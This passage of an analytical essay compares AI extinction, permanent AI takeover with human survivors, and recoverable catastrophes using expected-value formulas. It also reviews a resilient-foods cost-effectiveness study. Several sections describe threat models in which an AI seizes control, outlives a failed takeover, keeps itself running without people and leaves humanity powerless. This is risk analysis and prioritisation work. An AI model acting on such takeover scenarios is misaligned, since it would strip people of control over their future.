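Recurring plague was enough to hold down Europe's population for a century after the Black Death. An AI that survived a failed takeover could do similar harm, and it could learn from its defeat. It might also threaten every group of survivors at once, however far apart they lived. Survivors might not know whether copies of the AI remained, and would then have to choose between using old computers that might contain it and abandoning the knowledge stored on them.

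An AI could keep survivors from rebuilding only as long as it could keep itself running. If it destroyed the human economy before it could supply its own electricity and chips, it would eventually stop working, and survivors could rebuild as they would after a war. The long-run danger is therefore greatest from an AI that can maintain itself without people.

If such an AI took over and let people live, population and economic output, the usual measures of recovery, could be very misleading. The AI could give people a billionth of the Sun's energy output, which is about twice all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and still keep almost all of it. Population and output might then grow far beyond today's levels while people still had no power to decide their future. Whether they could ever regain that power depends on lock-in, and we can't learn much about that from demographic and economic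 evidence.

Dependence on automated systems could slow recovery even if no AI were hostile. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that as AI becomes embedded in essential services, its failures could cause widespread disruption. If many countries relied on the same few models, one fault could affect them all.

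People would also forget how to do without the systems. Suppose working life lasts 40 years, and AI takes over a job and nobody new learns it. Half of the people who could do the job will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. Bombed cities in Japan still had people who knew how to run a railway or a factory, but a city that had automated those jobs for two generations might have intact machines and nobody who could operate them by hand. Countries could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by training some people to run essential systems manually.

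Surviving AI models could speed recovery. Unlike a book, a model can answer questions about the particular pump or infection someone is dealing with. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits, so it fits on a good laptop. One traditional windmill fitted with a generator could keep more than 50 such laptops running day and night.

Putz expects a rebuilding society to invest heavily in recovering the earlier civilisation's knowledge, since it would be fascinating and valuable. AI models would make that knowledge much easier to find and use. But they might give wrong answers, so survivors would have to test their advice carefully where mistakes could kill. Robots could replace some of the missing workers, but only until they needed parts that nobody could make.

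Laptops and storage drives break down, so this help would be greatest in the first decade or two, when it could determine whether some industry keeps running.

### Would survivors get a second chance with AI?

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* considers a case in which an engineered pandemic destroys civilisation shortly before someone would have built an AI that killed everyone. It asks whether the collapse would prevent the AI catastrophe or only delay it by about a century.

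Let p be the chance that the arrival of powerful AI goes well if there is no collapse. Let r be the chance that survivors rebuild far enough to try again, and q the chance that it goes well then. Leaving aside the people killed, a collapse improves humanity's long-run prospects only if

r × q > p

| Chance of success without a collapse | Chance of success needed the second time, if r is 90% |
| --- | --- |
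| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 83% |
| Over 90% | Impossible |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly end in disaster might see a collapse as a reprieve. To agree, anyone more hopeful would need a good reason to think survivors would handle AI better than we will.

Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that catastrophes make war more likely, and that countries at war take risks to get powerful technology first. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, in a project that needed over 130,000 people. Conflicts later drove India, Pakistan and Israel to develop nuclear weapons. Governments that feared each other might similarly rush to build AI, with little time for safety and little interest in sharing control.

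Tomasik also thinks today's world is unusually peaceful and democratic by historical standards, so a collapse would risk replacing it with something worse. He expects technology to return more reliably than democracy, because military competition forces countries to develop it. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* similarly separates recovering technology from recovering values. It asks how many of 100 worlds that collapsed and then fully regained their technology would have worse values than ours, and how many would have better ones. Nobody has the data to answer this, and a world that had learned from a terrible mistake might end up with better values.

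There are some reasons for hope. Tomasik mentions a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither could solve alone. After the Second World War, countries founded the United Nations to try to prevent another. A slower economy might also give people more time to think about AI before building it. But Tomasik points out that slower progress would also delay the growth of understanding, and that wars have often led to more wars.

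Survivors would also have an economic reason to rebuild AI. Workers would be scarce, as they were after the Black Death, so machines that could replace them would be especially valuable. Research papers and old models would probably survive, and developers might need only enough chips and electricity to resume the earlier work. They could have powerful AI again long before the population recovered, and a poorer society would have less to spend on making it safe.

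For these reasons, a collapse would probably lower the chance of success. A smaller disaster seems more likely to help, because it could frighten governments into acting while their institutions still worked. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They could be wrong, since many countries were unprepared for COVID despite earlier outbreaks.

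## Comparing the three AI outcomes in one calculation

The best use of money against AI risk depends on how much of the future each outcome would cost and how far the money could lower its probability. One formula covers all three outcomes:

value of a programme = Δp(extinction) × L(extinction) + Δp(control) × L(control) + Δp(survivors) × L(survivors)

Each Δp is how many percentage points the programme takes off an outcome's probability, and each L is the share of the future's value that the outcome would destroy. "Control" means a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless, and "survivors" means any other catastrophe with survivors. Each event belongs to only one group, so a takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction.

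For a catastrophe with survivors,

L = 1 − q × v

where q is the chance that the survivors recover and v is the value of the recovered future, compared with the future humanity would otherwise have had. A slow recovery, worse values or depleted resources would lower v. For extinction and permanent loss of control, L is 1 minus the value of whatever follows, such as a new intelligent species or a civilisation of AI systems.

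Suppose a company screens orders for synthetic DNA, which lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic with survivors by 0.2 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 0.01 points. If the pandemic would destroy 6.9% of the future and extinction all of it, the screening is worth 0.2% × 0.069 + 0.01% × 1, or about 0.024% of the future. More than half of that comes from lowering the chance of the pandemic with survivors.

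### How much easier the smaller catastrophe must be to prevent

The research group Rethink Priorities assumes in its model of existential risk that nothing of value follows extinction. Under that assumption, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as lowering the chance of a catastrophe with survivors by 1/(1 − qv) percentage points.

If survivors have a 95% chance of recovering and the recovered future is 98% as good, the catastrophe reduces the expected value of the future by 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Preventing it must then be about 14.5 times as achievable as preventing extinction to be worth as much. If survivors have only a 70% chance of recovering and the recovered future is 90% as good, the loss is 37%, and preventing the catastrophe needs to be only 2.7 times as achievable as preventing extinction.

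| Chance of recovery | Recovered future as good | 98% as good | 90% as good | 70% as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 34 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

*How many times as achievable preventing a catastrophe with survivors must be to match preventing extinction.*

When recovery is very likely, the quality of the recovered future, v, matters most. At a 95% chance of recovery, lowering v from 0.98 to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 14.5 to 3. Most estimates of recovery, such as MacAskill's 95%, cover only the chance of recovery, q. One early set of Arepo's guesses, which includes later perils, makes a fall to pre-industrial technology 56% as bad as extinction, which implies a threshold of 1.8.

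The formula assigns no value to a failed recovery, which slightly overstates the loss. If survivors who never recovered still had a future worth a tenth of ours, the loss in the 70% case would fall from 37% to 34%.

A more serious problem is that industry would usually survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so estimates of recovery from total collapse don't apply. If one in five such catastrophes led to collapse and the loss of 37% of the future, and the others led to a loss of 1%, the average loss would be 8.2% and the threshold would be about 12. The 37% loss therefore seems reasonable for the worst catastrophes with survivors, but too high for a typical one.

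### What the forecasts imply

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Subtracting extinction leaves 9% for catastrophes with survivors, or 3 for every extinction. The superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38% give a ratio of 4.6. (These are rough, because the difference between two medians need not be anyone's median estimate.)

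Both ratios are well below 14.5 but above 2.7. With a 6.9% loss, preventing extinction is worth three to five times as much as preventing catastrophes with survivors. With a 37% loss, preventing catastrophes with survivors is worth 1.1 times as much as preventing extinction using the experts' figures, and 1.7 times as much using the superforecasters'. The two are worth the same when q × v is 0.67 using the experts' figures, or 0.78 using the superforecasters'.

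This comparison assumes that the same money would remove the same fraction of each risk. If $100 million would prevent a tenth of extinctions, for example, it would also have to prevent a tenth of the other catastrophes. There is no strong reason to expect this. People already know how to stockpile protective equipment and keep manual controls for power stations, while nobody has yet had to control an AI far more capable than its makers. But catastrophes with survivors have many different causes, and preventing a tenth of them might require a dozen separate programmes.

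When Alexandrie and Eden use the long-term value ratio, they assume instead that the last dollar saves the same number of present lives wherever policymakers spend it. A dollar spent on preventing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would then lower the chance of that catastrophe by ten times as much as a dollar spent on preventing extinction would lower the chance of extinction. That is more than twice the ratio that the forecasts suggest. Even so, preventing the catastrophe would protect less long-term value per dollar than preventing extinction if the catastrophe would destroy 6.9% of the future's value, but far more if it would destroy 37%.

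The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe with survivors is therefore 2.3 times as likely as extinction by the experts' estimates, and 8 times as likely by the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' ratio is higher than their ratio for AI alone because they think other catastrophes are much less likely than AI catastrophes to kill everyone.

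The AI figures also combine recoverable catastrophes with permanent takeovers. If permanent takeovers made up a third of the experts' 9%, recoverable catastrophes would be only twice as likely as extinction. Preventing extinction would then be worth more than preventing recoverable catastrophes, even if each of those caused a 37% loss.

Estimates of the probability of extinction have not clearly changed in more recent forecasts. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%. AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, the same as the experts' median four years earlier.

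### When the speed of recovery matters

If humanity's future is vast, a delay alone would lose very little of it. Ord estimates that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, so even a delay of 50 million years would lose only about 1%.

Survivors might also die in a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, before they rebuilt the means to protect themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. At that rate, a species would have a 10% chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, the same method lowers the bound to 1 in 870,000.

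| Time to recover | Share of reachable universe lost | Extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction at 1 in 87,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 0.000004% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.6% | 5.6% |

At 1 in 87,000, a year's exposure to natural disasters does about 57,000 times as much harm as a year's delay. But both rates are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. Our ancestors' survival might also make the risk look lower than it is, since only a species that survived could study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for this bias, and in their simplest model it raises the limit to at most 1 in 53,000 a year, which would make the risk over 5,000 years 9%. They find a larger bias only if intelligence like ours always takes about the same long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

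Natural extinction risks add to the expected harm of a catastrophe only if humanity would otherwise have escaped them. A civilisation that can deflect asteroids is safer than one that cannot, so a collapse would extend the dangerous period. If a modern society were as vulnerable as a collapsed one, the collapse would add no natural extinction risk.

Suppose the added risk is the only thing that makes a recovered future less valuable, and survivors who escape natural disasters have a 95% chance of recovering. If the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 87,000 a year, the threshold is 19 for a 200-year recovery and 9.7 for a 5,000-year recovery. Faster recovery therefore helps even in a vast future. At that risk, shortening recovery from 5,000 years to 1,000 would do slightly more good than raising the chance of recovery from 95% to 99%. But if the risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, raising the chance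 of recovery would do about nine times as much good as shortening it.

Human-made dangers could be much worse than natural ones. If a surviving AI or an engineered pathogen had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the chance of extinction over a 200-year recovery would be 18%.

The speed of recovery matters most if humanity's future is short. Suppose it would end at a fixed date anyway and the years spent rebuilding are worth nothing. Recovery then restores only the years left after rebuilding. The thresholds below assume a 95% chance of recovery.

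| Time to recover | Future of 1,000 years | Future of 10,000 years | Future of 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 5,000 years | 1 | 1.9 | 18 |

If humanity has 1,000 years left, survivors who need 5,000 years to rebuild will never finish, so the catastrophe is as bad as extinction. The same recovery hardly changes the threshold if humanity has a million years left.

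Rethink Priorities calculated the value of reducing extinction risk for 20 combinations of future risk and growth, and found it to be enormous only in some of them. In one worked example, extinction risk is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. Humanity's expected future is then about 5,100 years. If rebuilding left those risks unchanged, losing the next 200 years would reduce that by about 3%, and losing the next 5,000 would reduce it by 62%.

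### Extinction and loss of control under the same AI

A lasting AI would control nearly all of the future whether or not it killed everyone. If w is the value of the AI's own future and h is the value of the human lives it allows,

L(extinction) = 1 − w

L(control) = 1 − w − h

The two outcomes differ by h. If people kept a billionth of the available resources and used them as well as humanity would have used the rest, h would be about a billionth, so the two outcomes would be almost equally bad in the long run.

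| What happens afterwards | Loss if everyone dies | Loss if people survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lasting AI creates nothing of value | 100% | Just under 100% |
| A lasting AI creates a future half as good as ours | 50% | 50% |
| A lasting AI causes suffering half as bad as our future would be good | 150% | 150% |
| The AI breaks down | 51% | 6.9% |

In the last row, the figure for extinction comes from the earlier example of a replacement species, and the figure for human survivors uses the 95% chance of a recovery 98% as good. Extinction is then over seven times as bad as a takeover with survivors. Whether the AI could keep itself running therefore matters more for the long run than how many people it killed.

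Which outcome matters more also depends on how often people would survive a takeover. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the other three-quarters leave survivors. If no survivors ever regained control, those takeovers would account for three-quarters of the expected loss from all takeovers.

The value of making an AI care slightly about people depends on how much weight one gives to future people. Suppose developers could not prevent a takeover, but could give the AI a small motive to keep everyone alive. That would save over 8 billion present lives but preserve almost none of the long-run value. Someone who counts only present people should be willing to spend a great deal on it, while someone who cares mainly about the far future should spend the money on preventing takeovers.

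The value of the AI's future also affects the comparison with recoverable catastrophes. If w is 0.5, AI-caused extinction destroys only half of the future's value, and the threshold of 14.5 falls to 7.2. If w is 0.95, a recoverable catastrophe that destroys 6.9% of the future's value is slightly worse than either AI outcome. Few people would be confident enough in an AI's future to accept that, but the case for preventing AI takeover still depends heavily on what the AI would do.

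### Preparing to recover: resilient foods

Money can also go toward improving the survivors' prospects instead of preventing the catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 9% chance of happening and v is 0.98, raising the chance of recovery from 95% to 96% is worth 0.09 × 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.09% of the future, which is as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares preparing to produce resilient foods with research on AGI safety. Resilient foods need little or no sunlight, so they could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia blocked the sun for 5 to 10 years. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

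The study has two versions. One uses a survey of global catastrophe researchers, along with inputs that Denkenberger chose, and the other uses Sandberg's estimates.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future the war would cost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
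| How long the preparation would stay useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

The losses of 42% and 7% are close to the 37% and 6.9% calculated above. The first pair gives thresholds of 2.4 and 14.3, so even people who study these risks disagree enough about recovery to reverse the ranking.

Multiplying Sandberg's averages (75 × 0.005 × 0.07 × 0.2) implies that preparation would save about 0.5% of the future. The survey version gives about 1.5%, plus whatever preparation saves in smaller food crises. Those crises matter a lot in the survey version, where the loss from a sudden 10% drop in world food production is 13% of the future, compared with 0.03% in Sandberg's estimate.

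In the model's AGI safety calculation, the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 5%, and extinction counts as the same loss as an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The model includes around 500 people working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, at a cost of $6 million per career, or $3 billion in total. Doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes on average, lowering the chance of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points.

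Denkenberger and colleagues ran the model 32,000 times, drawing each input from a range instead of using its average.

| Spending on resilient foods | Advantage over AGI safety | Confidence that resilient foods are more cost-effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next dollar | 400 times (survey), 100 times (Sandberg) | 98%, 99% |
| Average of the whole programme | 20 times, 10 times | 92%, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 4 times | 84%, 93% |

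The next dollar has such a large advantage because Denkenberger and colleagues compare preparing resilient foods for catastrophes, on which people had directly spent under $1 million, with a field they expect to have $3 billion. They also assume that returns diminish steadily, so the first dollars do the most good. To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's.

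The confidence figures cover uncertainty about the inputs but not about whether the model is right. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Two of the respondents were among the study's authors, and four were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods.

Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The most critical reviewer called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could mitigate some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The reviewer doubted that a little research beforehand would be enough to produce and distribute the food afterwards, when the war might have destroyed the supply chains. If the money achieves nothing until someone has developed a usable food, the next dollar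 could have no value.

The same reviewer objected to using AGI safety as the only comparison, because a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent next to a poor case for AGI safety. The reviewer thought the study should also have compared preparation with doing nothing. The study also never tested a discount rate on costs or benefits.

In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues accepted that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They argued that early research is cheap and makes success more likely, which would justify the high value of the next dollar. They also said they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods rather than take it from AGI safety.

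The criticism of the cost estimate is serious because, if preparation cost ten times as much, the 100 millionth dollar would probably lose its fourfold to sixfold advantage. The AI inputs are also old, since the study cites GPT-3 as its example of recent progress. It also treats nuclear war and AI as independent, although a war could destroy chip factories and AI could affect the chance of war. The study makes a good case for spending the first few million dollars on resilient foods, but a much weaker one for ranking the whole field above AGI safety.

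A companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, gives more modest results. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues are 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss would be more cost-effective than AGI safety. They still call AGI safety more important overall and think it should receive more money in total. Additional money can do more good on a neglected problem even when that problem should not get the largest budget.

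### How the four views rank the outcomes

To compare the views, suppose AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, a 6% chance of taking over and leaving survivors, and a 6% chance of contributing to some other catastrophe with survivors. These probabilities are invented, although the first is the experts' median. Suppose also that the same amount of money would reduce any one of these risks by a tenth. Each outcome's score is then its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause.

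- **Extinction first.** Extinction costs the whole future. People eventually undo 70% of takeovers with little lasting loss, and other catastrophes cost 6.9% of the future.
- **Large catastrophes with survivors matter as much.** Other catastrophes permanently halve the population and so cost 50% of the future. The remaining assumptions are the same.
- **Permanent loss of control first.** People undo only 10% of takeovers, and AI systems create nothing of value. Other catastrophes cost 6.9%.
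- **The coming decades only.** The loss is the share of present people who die: everyone in an extinction, 35% in a takeover with survivors and 25% in other catastrophes.

| View | Extinction | Takeover with survivors | Other catastrophe with survivors | What would reverse the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction first | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | People undo fewer than half of takeovers, or other catastrophes cost over half of the future |
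| Large catastrophes with survivors matter as much | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | The population eventually returns to trend |
| Permanent loss of control first | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 | People undo more than half of takeovers, or the AI's future is over 92% as good as ours |
| The coming decades only | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Living under AI rule costs survivors more than 23% of the value of their lives |

*Expected loss from each outcome, in percentage points of the future's value, or of present lives in the last row.*
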